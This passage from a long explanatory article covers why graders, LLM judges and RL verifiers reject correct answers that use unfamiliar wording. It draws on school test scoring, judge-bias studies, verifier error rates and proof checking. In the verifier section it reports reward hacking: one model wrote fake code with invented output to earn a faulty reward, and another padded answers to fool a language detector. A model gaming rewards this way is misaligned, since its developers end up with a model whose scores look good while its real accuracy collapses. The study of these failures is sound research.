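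Retrieval avoids retraining. *CHiL(L)Grader* split the data-mining lecture notes into segments and gave a Llama 3.1 model that had not been fine-tuned the three segments most similar to each question. This raised QWK from 0.289 to 0.443. Putting five scored examples in the prompt, without any notes, gave 0.603. Three examples alone gave 0.587, but adding the notes lowered this to 0.491. The paper suggests that lecture notes help a model recall facts but do not show how the teacher awards marks.

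Even the gain from 0.289 to 0.443 may have little to do with the course's vocabulary. A more detailed prompt telling the model to consider correctness, completeness and clarity reached 0.477 without notes or examples. The program also chose the segments by their similarity to the question, not to the student's answer. When a student used a term from week five, the model received the lecturer's explanation of it only if that passage resembled the question. Searching with the student's words as well might find more of the relevant passages, but the researchers did not try it.

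### Errors the teacher never sees

A confidence gate sends a teacher the answers that the grader is unsure about, but a grader can confidently reject unfamiliar wording. In the data-mining test, 89.1% of the 46 accepted grades were within one point of the correct grade. About five were off by more than a point, and in real use those errors would have become final. They would also have been missing from the next round of training, which uses only answers that a teacher has corrected. A grader that confidently rejects "differential survival" can therefore go through repeated rounds of training without learning the term.

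A related problem arises in the last step of the cycle, when the program refits the temperature on the answers that the gate accepted. Refitting requires knowing which of those grades were right. The researchers could look this up, but a school would have no teacher's grades for those answers. If the school treated the accepted grades as correct, the grader would appear to be right every time, and the fitted temperature would make it more confident still. According to the paper, the system needs no changes for use with real teachers, but a school would at least have to add human grades for some of the accepted answers.

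Texas avoids the gap by retraining on a random sample. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, describes how this was done for 9.7 million answers. For most questions, people scored a random sample of roughly 10% of the answers, regardless of the engine's confidence. The engine does not learn from one answer to the next, but the contractors retrained it on part of this sample while testing was still under way, so it was updated with the current year's writing.

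In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 500 contained a new term, and the grader wrongly rejected 40 of those. A 10% random sample would include about 50 answers with the term, of which about four would be wrong rejections. The grader would then have about 50 examples of how people score answers that use the term. Deliberately adding more of the 500 to the sample would give the grader more examples.

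The Texas filter for unfamiliar vocabulary does not provide those extra examples. According to the Texas Education Agency report, the filter compares the length of the known words in an answer with the length of the whole answer, so one unknown word in an essay makes little difference. Expert scorers gave zeros to 97% to 100% of the flagged answers, depending on the question. The filter seems to catch little besides gibberish, and the report says the state could consider no longer sending these answers to people.

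### Rescoring after an update

Updating a grader doesn't change the marks it has already given. If a grader is updated in April to accept "differential survival", a student who used the term in March keeps the low score until somebody runs the answer through the grader again.

In spring 2024, Texas rescored all the answers after retraining the engine, including those that had arrived before the retraining. People scored any answers that the new version flagged as uncertain, and Texas kept existing human scores. Students did not see their marks change, because the Texas Education Agency sends out results only when all testing is complete. The weakness of this process is that the contractors must wait for enough human scores before they can retrain the engine. The technical report lists faster human scoring as something to work on.

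A school that returns marks at once has a harder choice, because regrading may lower marks that students have already seen. When Texas reviews typed answers, it lowers no marks. That policy is easy to defend when experts have found specific correct answers that were marked wrong, but harder to defend when a school regrades a whole class with an updated language model, because keeping only the increases would let random differences between the versions push the average up.

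Rescoring on request helps only the students whose schools know how to ask. Texas received only 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, less than a twentieth of the 2026 number. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that requests increased because awareness grew as superintendents talked to one another and the media covered the subject. A school that knows what an update fixed can instead search its stored answers for the new term and rescore every answer that contains it.

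Rescoring can also create errors if the standard changed at the same time as the vocabulary. In the evolution course, a grader retrained after the lecture on recombination would take marks away from students who answered "mutation" in week two, when that was enough. The operator needs to store the date and rubric with every answer, and rescore early answers with a version that has been trained on the new words but applies the old standard. If no such version exists, a teacher will have to reread those answers.

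## Language models as judges of unfamiliar answers

Like schools, developers of AI systems can have too many written answers for people to mark. A test of a language model can produce thousands, so developers often use an LLM judge, another large language model that scores or compares answers. They also use judges to reward models during training. A judge does not depend on a set of scored answers, so it is unlikely to reject "mutant gene" merely because few students wrote it. But its own knowledge or preferences can lead it to reject a correct answer.

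### What a judge has to go on

With a reference answer, the judge's prompt contains the question *q*, the reference *r* and the candidate answer *c*. The judge returns a verdict *v*, usually "correct" or "incorrect":

$$v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$$

Without a reference, the judge has only the question *q* and the answer *c*, so it has to compare the answer with what it learned in training, called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. The judge also needs this knowledge when it has a reference, for example to recognize that "a mutant gene" and "mutation" express the same idea.

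Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much judges depend on what the prompt contains. In one case, a system retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not give a cost, although one gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the error.

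The researchers measured balanced accuracy on a collection of such claims. This is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, although their prices differed by a factor of ten or more.

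A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer but did harm on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. Giving the judge the source article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated departures from the reference as faults.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a prompt that tells the judge to act mainly as a matcher of meaning and style and to pick the output more similar to the reference. This instruction would put a correct answer in new wording at a disadvantage. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that excessive reliance on the supplied reference was the clearest failure it tested.

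Language models that grade answers against a reference tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters assessed GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. People accepted 72% of the answers, so the judge rejected 15% of the answers they considered acceptable. Some of these rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the reference, so unfamiliar wording was not the only cause.

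### When stored knowledge overrides the reference

A judge can also give the reference too little weight. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the reference, "Shere Khan", with "Bing Russell", and had GPT-4o write a sentence-long answer to match each. They gave the judge every combination of reference and answer. A judge that follows its instructions should accept an answer that matches the reference in its prompt and reject one that doesn't.

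They tested 13 judges on up to 1,000 questions from each of four collections. A random swap replaced the reference with the answer to some other question, exchanging a person for a person or a number for a number. A plausible swap replaced it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The losses were generally largest with random swaps on SciQ, a collection of science questions. The table gives percentages for four of the judges on that test.

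| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted answers matching the swapped reference | Rejected the original answers under the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that agreed with the reference it was given. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections. Its few errors under swapped references were mostly the opposite kind, accepting the original answer even though the new reference contradicted it. The same was true of the reasoning version of Qwen 3, which works through a problem in writing before giving a verdict.

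GPT-4o was right that Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy, so its rejections were not false negatives if answers should be scored against the facts. The experiment measures whether a judge follows a reference that it has reason to doubt. A judge that doesn't follow the reference can produce false negatives when the reference is right and the judge's own knowledge is wrong or out of date.

Two results suggest that judges behave better in that situation. GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points on plausible swaps, which look more like a real disagreement, compared with 27 to 49 on random swaps. The losses were also small on questions whose answers change quickly, perhaps because the judges had less established knowledge that could conflict with the reference.

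To test whether stored knowledge was the cause, Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions itself. They kept only the questions where its answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The gap in accuracy between original and swapped references nearly disappeared, so the gap had come from references that contradicted what the judges had learned, not from the swap alone.

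On the control questions, the original reference disagreed with the judge, yet the judge followed it about as accurately as it followed its own answer. Genuine references that contradict a judge may therefore cause much less trouble than "Bing Russell" did. But a judge may hold a wrong answer only weakly, and some of the disagreements were minor, such as "secularism" against "separationism" for the separation of church and state.

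The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost on SciQ when the reference changed.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
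| Written reasoning, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction helped slightly in both cases. Written reasoning improved grading on plausible swaps but worsened it on random ones. In the 50 random-swap cases that the researchers inspected, GPT-4o gave the right verdict without written reasoning but the wrong one with it, because the reasoning relied on facts about the world. Changing the judge made more difference than any of these prompts, since GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same random swaps with the standard prompt. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples in which the reference contradicts the model's existing knowledge, but did not test this.

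Judges seem to override ordinary references rarely. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in 30 checked verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge had ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge, but it did so to accept an answer to a different reading of an ambiguous question. Thirty verdicts are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

### An outdated key and an outdated judge

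A reference answer can become outdated. SelfAware, a 2023 set of test questions, gives China as the most populous country, but India has since overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often outdated references penalise correct answers. They searched five well-known test sets for questions whose answers can change, looked up the current answers on the web, and compared these with the stored answers and with the responses of eight language models.

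Their evaluation misleading rate is the share of these questions on which a model's answer *ŷ* matches the current answer *y*\* but not the stored answer *y*:

$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{*} \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i \neq y_i\right]$$

| Test set | Stored answers that differ from current ones | Misleading rate, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|
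| TriviaQA (2017) | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

These percentages apply only to time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a model's total score is smaller. They also depend on the web search, and annotators found that about 90% of the retrieved answers they checked matched the evidence from that search. The BoolQ figure looks especially high, because BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers and nearly two-thirds of those answers would have had to reverse.

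GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on Natural Questions, 24.1% out of a possible 24.2%, which would mean it gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed. That rate may be inflated, because Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the "current" answers from the search results. The other seven models' rates on that set, between 9.5% and 16.0%, are probably a better guide.

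An outdated key is a different problem from an outdated judge, whose training data ended before the fact changed. Suppose the answer to be judged is "India", which is correct:

| | Judge follows the key | Judge relies on stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Key outdated, judge up to date | Rejects "India" | Accepts "India" |
| Key up to date, judge outdated | Accepts "India" | Rejects "India" |
| Both outdated | Rejects "India" | Rejects "India" |

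Telling the judge to use only the reference therefore fixes the error in the second row but causes the one in the first. In the third row, the judge and the key agree, so the operator gets no warning.

Outside evidence can help in all three rows. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a grader called FactForm that gives full credit to an answer that matches the reference, unless the answer contains a serious factual error. When the answer doesn't match, FactForm consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A language model writes the search queries from the question alone, so the answer being graded can't influence which facts are retrieved. If the note doesn't settle whether the answer is correct, the judge relies on its stored knowledge.

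The researchers compared FactForm with judges that had only the references, using answers from five AI systems to general-knowledge questions. Two people looked up the facts for each of 400 answers, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale from 0 to 1, three reference-only judges scored correct answers 0.161 to 0.198 too low on average, while FactForm scored them 0.082 too low, about half the error or less. FactForm scored wrong answers 0.073 too high, about the same as one of those judges but worse than the strictest, which scored them 0.027 too high.

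Much of the gain came on questions whose references were incomplete rather than outdated. In the development data, judging by the references alone was too strict on 66 of 624 answers and too lenient on 5. Most of the overly strict judgments occurred where the reference list lacked a correct answer, as with the key that omitted New Mexico.

A judge's confidence is almost no help in detecting whether its knowledge is outdated, according to *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked six models who held various posts or owned various companies, using 1,342 facts with dated histories. They tested existing methods based on a model's uncertainty, consistency or likely correctness. Given one fact that had changed since the model's training and one that had not, these methods ranked the changed fact as more suspect 49% to 56%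 of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations did so 80% to 93% of the time. In a simulation where the operator could look up only 20% of the facts, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. It needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out models usually do not give. The six models were answering questions themselves, and nobody has shown that the classifier works as well when a model judges somebody else's answer. A newer judge would know more recent facts, but changing versions can also make a judge harsher or more lenient, as it did with the Brazilian essays.

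### Do judges check that a document is current?

Some judges get a record of what has changed, so they don't have to rely on memory. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when that record has gaps. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards, because the publisher's index lists which document replaced which. Each question asked which document specified a certain technology on a certain date. The judge saw an answer that cited one document, plus the titles, dates and abstracts of an older document and a newer one.

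In 48 cases the answer was wrong because it cited a document that another had already replaced. Other answers looked similar but were correct: some cited the old document for a date before its replacement existed, and some cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With a complete record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 wrong answers, which a simple lookup could also do.

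The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The first three columns of figures show how many of those 24 errors each judge caught. The last three show how many of 48 correct answers each judge rejected when the older document was still in force.

| Judge | Caught, no record | Caught, record with gaps | Caught, gaps and a warning | Wrongly rejected, no record | Wrongly rejected, record with gaps | Wrongly rejected, gaps and a warning |
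|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The judges could infer most of the replacements from the two documents, but often stopped doing so when they were given a record. Three of them began inferring replacements again after a warning that the record was incomplete, but they also repeated most of their earlier wrong rejections. This suggests that they had switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents instead of weighing one against the other. Every wrongly rejected answer in the test without a record involved two documents with nearly identical titles. A few of those rejections are debatable, because the newer document defined a new version of the technology and a reader might reasonably prefer it.

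In a pilot, the older model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that were correct on the date in question. Its high catch rate did not make it a reliable grader, because it was rejecting old documents whatever the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the wrong rejections from 43 to 5, the clearest success of any prompt change described here.

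GPT-4o ignored references that contradicted what it had learned, while these newer judges followed a faulty record. The tasks may explain the difference. GPT-4o could identify Mowgli's enemy without the reference, and the false reference was absurd. The judges of the RFC answers had to infer from two abstracts that one document had replaced the other, and a record that listed the older document as current was believable. Shah and colleagues caution that they tested four judges on one collection and cannot say why the judges relied on the record.

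### A preference for familiar text

Training makes some ways of writing more familiar to a model than others, and two early studies linked this familiarity to the scores that model judges give. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. They used a related model to measure each summary's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Summaries that GPT-4 gave the top score for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it gave a 2 averaged 8.15. For the experts, the figures were 6.36 and 6.80. The experts also rated predictable text slightly higher, but the difference was much larger for GPT-4.

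Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that choose the better of two responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred another model's. The researchers could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, but most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text could look like a preference for its own work.

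In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) extended the question to models from the same family, such as a large and a small Llama. Models from four families served as both judges and candidates, and no judge assessed its own output. Every judge compared every pair of candidates in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

A strong model family wins often with any judge, so the researchers held the candidate fixed and compared judges. Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the other three. The Yi judge did not favor its own family overall, but it gave that family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. Across all four families, the average advantage from a family's own judge was 6.7 points.

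Same-family answers were also more predictable to the judge. Their mean log-probability per token, or word piece, was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families. The corresponding perplexities are:

$$e^{0.69} \approx 2 \qquad\qquad e^{1.38} \approx 4$$

The researchers fitted a statistical model of the judges' choices with controls for answer quality, style and length. The coefficient for belonging to the same family was 0.299. Adding predictability to the model reduced that coefficient by 61%, to 0.116.

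That does not prove that familiarity caused 61% of the advantage. A clear, well-organised answer may be easy to predict and also deserve to win. If the judge's own model family tends to write such answers, predictability will correlate with preference without causing it. Adding a variable to this kind of statistical model can also change its coefficients for purely mathematical reasons.

The researchers had people blindly rate the quality of a subset of the answers. The same-family coefficient was 0.370 without those ratings and 0.382 with them, so rated quality did not explain the effect. But the two raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48) and could have missed real differences. Awuni and colleagues say a direct test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. Pairs of answers like those proposed earlier for "differential survival" would do this.

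Several remedies are still mostly proposals. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which an answer is unusually predictable, but they did not test this. Awuni and colleagues recommend that no candidate's model family dominate the panel of judges. They also recommend presenting each pair of answers in both orders, because reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Scoring those pairs as ties removes the effect of order, but also hides any real preference between the answers.

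### From preference to error

A judge's preference for familiar text becomes an error when it pushes a correct answer below a pass mark, or when it leads the judge to pick a wrong answer over a correct one. But a judge may prefer "Mutation changes DNA" to "A mutant gene alters the DNA" and still mark both correct. Most of the prompts in the studies by Wataoka and by Awuni had no single right answer, so their results cannot show how often judges mark correct answers wrong.

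*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges on multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. The judges had to choose between the correct option and a wrong one, and in some tests one option was in English and the other in a different language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English option whether or not it was correct, even though the prompt had told them to disregard the language of the answers.

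English text usually has lower perplexity for these models, so the researchers tested whether perplexity explained the preference. The correlation between the two was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. They then compared a model that used only the difference in perplexity with one that also included the language:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\text{ppl} + \sum_{n} \gamma_n\,\mathbb{1}(\text{language} = n)$$

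Here *y* is the strength of the judge's preference for the first answer, Δppl is the difference in log perplexity between the two answers, and each *γ* is the extra effect of one language. Adding the languages improved the predictions, so perplexity does not fully explain the judge's preference. The improvement was largest for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

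Perplexity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the test may understate its role. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each option in the judge's usual style, and they could not check all the rewrites by hand. Errors in the perplexity figures would make language seem more important than it is. Some judges did little better than chance on Yoruba and Swahili. They may have rejected correct answers because they could not understand them, and adjusting for familiarity would not fix that.

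## Checking AI answers that are new and correct

When a verifier's verdicts are used as training rewards, its errors change the model being trained. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models to reason, the model writes several answers to each question and the verifier gives each one a reward, usually 1 or 0. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. If the verifier rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form, training makes the model less likely to write them.

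### How errors weaken the reward

Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and *b* the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. If a share *p* of the model's answers is correct, the average reward is:

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.20, the average reward is 0.02 + 0.78*p*. If the model improves from 50% to 60% correct, its reward rises by 0.078 instead of 0.10, so the signal is weaker but still rewards improvement.

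Gupta and Joshi (2026) use the same model of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. They note that *a* on its own drops out because training compares each answer with the others to the same question, which leaves the factor 1 − *a* − *b*. When this factor is zero, the reward is unrelated to correctness, and when it is negative, wrong answers earn more reward than correct ones. The error rates below come from studies in their review.

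| Verifier | *a* | *b* | 1 − *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The first two rows use the same set of mathematics problems, and the third uses different data. By this factor alone, AceMath would train a model slightly better than the general language model would, although it rejects more than twice the share of correct answers. But the formula assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected.

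### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question. Four are correct in a familiar form, two are correct in a new form and two are wrong. The verifier accepts the first four and rejects the rest. A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each reward *r*<sub>i</sub> into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

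$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Four rewards of 1 and four of 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the accepted answers get a normalized reward of +1 and the rejected ones get −1. The table compares this verifier with a perfect one and with one that rejects two randomly chosen answers out of the six correct ones.

| Answers | Perfect verifier | Rejects the new form | Rejects two at random (average) |
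|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, familiar form | +0.58 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Two correct, new form | +0.58 | −1 | +0.33 |
| Two wrong | −1.73 | −1 | −1 |

Both faulty verifiers wrongly reject one in three correct answers. When the errors are random, training still encourages a correct answer in the new form on average, but when they all fall on the new form, training discourages it exactly as much as it does a wrong answer.

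If all eight answers are correct but in the new form, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a similar failure happens. Early in training, a rule-based verifier found no correct answer among the eight for 50% of questions. Language models that reread the answers found none for 35%.

### Which correct answers verifiers reject

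Xu and colleagues also had a language model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program, rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models checked these answers and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, while *b* is a share of the correct ones. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million answers, so Prime Verifier can have accepted at most about 775,000, which puts *b* at 10% or more. Gupta and Joshi's review reports similar average false-negative rates for rule-based checkers in mathematics, at 7% to 14%. On general science questions, the rates were 42% to 65%.

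In the *TinyV* data, correct answers were most often marked wrong because the model's answer or the reference used ordinary language. Formatting differences, such as a missing space, came second, and notation differences, such as an interval in place of an inequality, came third. A program that compares symbols can't match "all numbers greater than 2" to "*x* > 2" unless somebody has written a rule for it, just as an answer key needs an entry for "mutant gene".

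In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) identified false negatives without anyone having to reread answers. She took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change the mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a false negative. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across four checkers.

Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle, so those percentages cover somewhat different mixtures of rewrites. The 15,704 rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation allow a fairer comparison. Two configurations of the program Math-Verify rejected 50.0% and 37.2% of these, while an older program that tidies the text before comparing it rejected 4.4%. Changes to spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of all failures in Math-Verify's default configuration.

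This doesn't contradict the ranking in *TinyV*, because Xin chose which rewrites to make, and she acknowledges that they don't appear in equal proportions in real answers. A stray full stop is closer to a misspelling than to a new way of expressing an idea, and developers can handle it with a line or two of code. The answers in ordinary language are more like "mutant gene", and grading them correctly takes a verifier that can interpret the words.

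Looser matching can accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers accepts a number if it is within one part in ten thousand of the reference, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more.

### When training recovers from false negatives

The lasting effect on a model depends on whether it can find another way to give the same answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built specific faults into the verifier and used exact arithmetic to track how often the models were actually correct.

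One faulty verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of formatting code. The models stopped using the code and then reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, but later. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all the correct answers were in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model kept answering in English but added repetitive words that caused the language-detection program to misidentify the language. Both models recovered, but took longer than with the first verifier.

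In the eight-answer example, then, the −1 need not make the model less accurate. The model can give the same answer in the familiar form, but it loses the new way of expressing it.

Egashira and colleagues argue that training can at best plateau in a subject where the verifier rejects everything, since no answer earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi list this as a result of the study, but the experiments did not test such a case. The argument still seems right, and it probably applies to answers whose content is new. If the verifier rejects "1/2", a model can write "0.5" instead, but it cannot rewrite a new method as an old one and still be rewarded for the new method.

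False positives did more damage in the same experiments. When the verifier rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", one model learned to write fake code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier.

Studies disagree on whether false negatives only slow learning or also lower the final result. Xu and colleagues found that false negatives do both. Their remedy is TinyV, a small language model that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier has rejected. Training with TinyV took 6% longer and raised one Qwen model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5%.

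Nearly all of that gain came from one test, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to verify. Accuracy rose by 10 points on that test and changed by about a point or less on the other three. Prime Verifier scored those three and could still mark a correct answer wrong if its form was unfamiliar, so their results may understate the benefit. The training questions also came from a set chosen because Prime Verifier had marked correct answers to them wrong. The lower endpoint may only reflect a delay that was still under way when training stopped. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that whether a delay becomes a loss depends partly on the amount of training.

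Their review finds broad agreement that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the factor 1 − *a* − *b* was still 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics, so nobody knows how well these findings apply to other models and subjects.

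False negatives may also fall mainly on correct answers to hard problems, which are the ones that matter most. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. These rates were measured outside training.

### When the reference answer is wrong

These figures all assume that the reference answer is right, which is harder to guarantee for research than for schoolwork. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions from the experts who contributed them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

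The researchers mostly avoided the problem of correct answers taking different forms by asking for numbers. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material, but two correct formulas for this rate could look quite different. The final question gave values for the axion's speed and other quantities and asked for the rate at two axion masses, so that equivalent formulas would give the same numbers. Chandra and colleagues considered having a language model compare the formulas, but decided that this would add errors.

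Even correct numerical answers could be marked wrong. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions. The researchers extended the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used, but a later system that uses another legitimate convention could still be marked wrong.

At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have gotten several problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Each faulty reference would have lowered its score by two percentage points, and comparing the answers with the references more carefully could not have prevented this, because they did differ.

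Such cases become more common as AI systems improve. Suppose, for example, that 5% of reference answers are wrong and that a system, independently, gets 2% of problems wrong.

The system is right and the key is wrong on 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9% of problems. The key is right and the system is wrong on 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%, and both are wrong on 0.1%. So in about 70% of the disagreements, only the key is wrong.

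*TheoPhysEval* rechecked only the problems where Astra's answer disagreed with the key, so it would have missed any error the two shared. Independent calculations rarely produce the same wrong number, but some contributors had used AI tools on their own solutions, which makes a shared error more likely.

Faulty references occur outside physics too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of tax problems whose reference answers came from a program. The instructions given to the AI system set a minimum of zero for one line of the calculation, but the program did not apply it. Adding the minimum changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. A system that followed the instructions on those 27 problems would have been marked wrong.

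An AI reviewer can also misjudge correct work when its rubric is correct. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of AI agents on whole physics research projects, includes such mistakes under "false grading" in its list of failures. They often happen because the reviewer has not followed its instructions.

### Proof checking without resemblance

Mathematics has a way to check an answer without comparing it with another answer. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, is a language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. A core program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The kernel doesn't use a model proof, so a proof passes if every step is present and valid and fails otherwise, regardless of how familiar the argument is.

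The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows the difference this makes. The conjecture concerns a problem in which many constraints have to hold at once. Roughly, it states that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains. OpenAI released a proof on October 6, 2026, among hundreds of results from an internal model.

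*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years and read the paper that night. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the long code and the short code, which specialists already knew. She also found the paper horribly written, with citations that were often irrelevant. Aaronson added that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far.

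A grader that checked for the expected construction would have found no match. A language-model judge that favors familiar text might have marked the paper down for its style. The proof came with a Lean certificate, which can be checked whether or not the construction is expected or the style is familiar.

A proof checker can also handle proofs that are too long for people to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had produced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean code is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need about 200 days to read it.

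### What a proof checker leaves open

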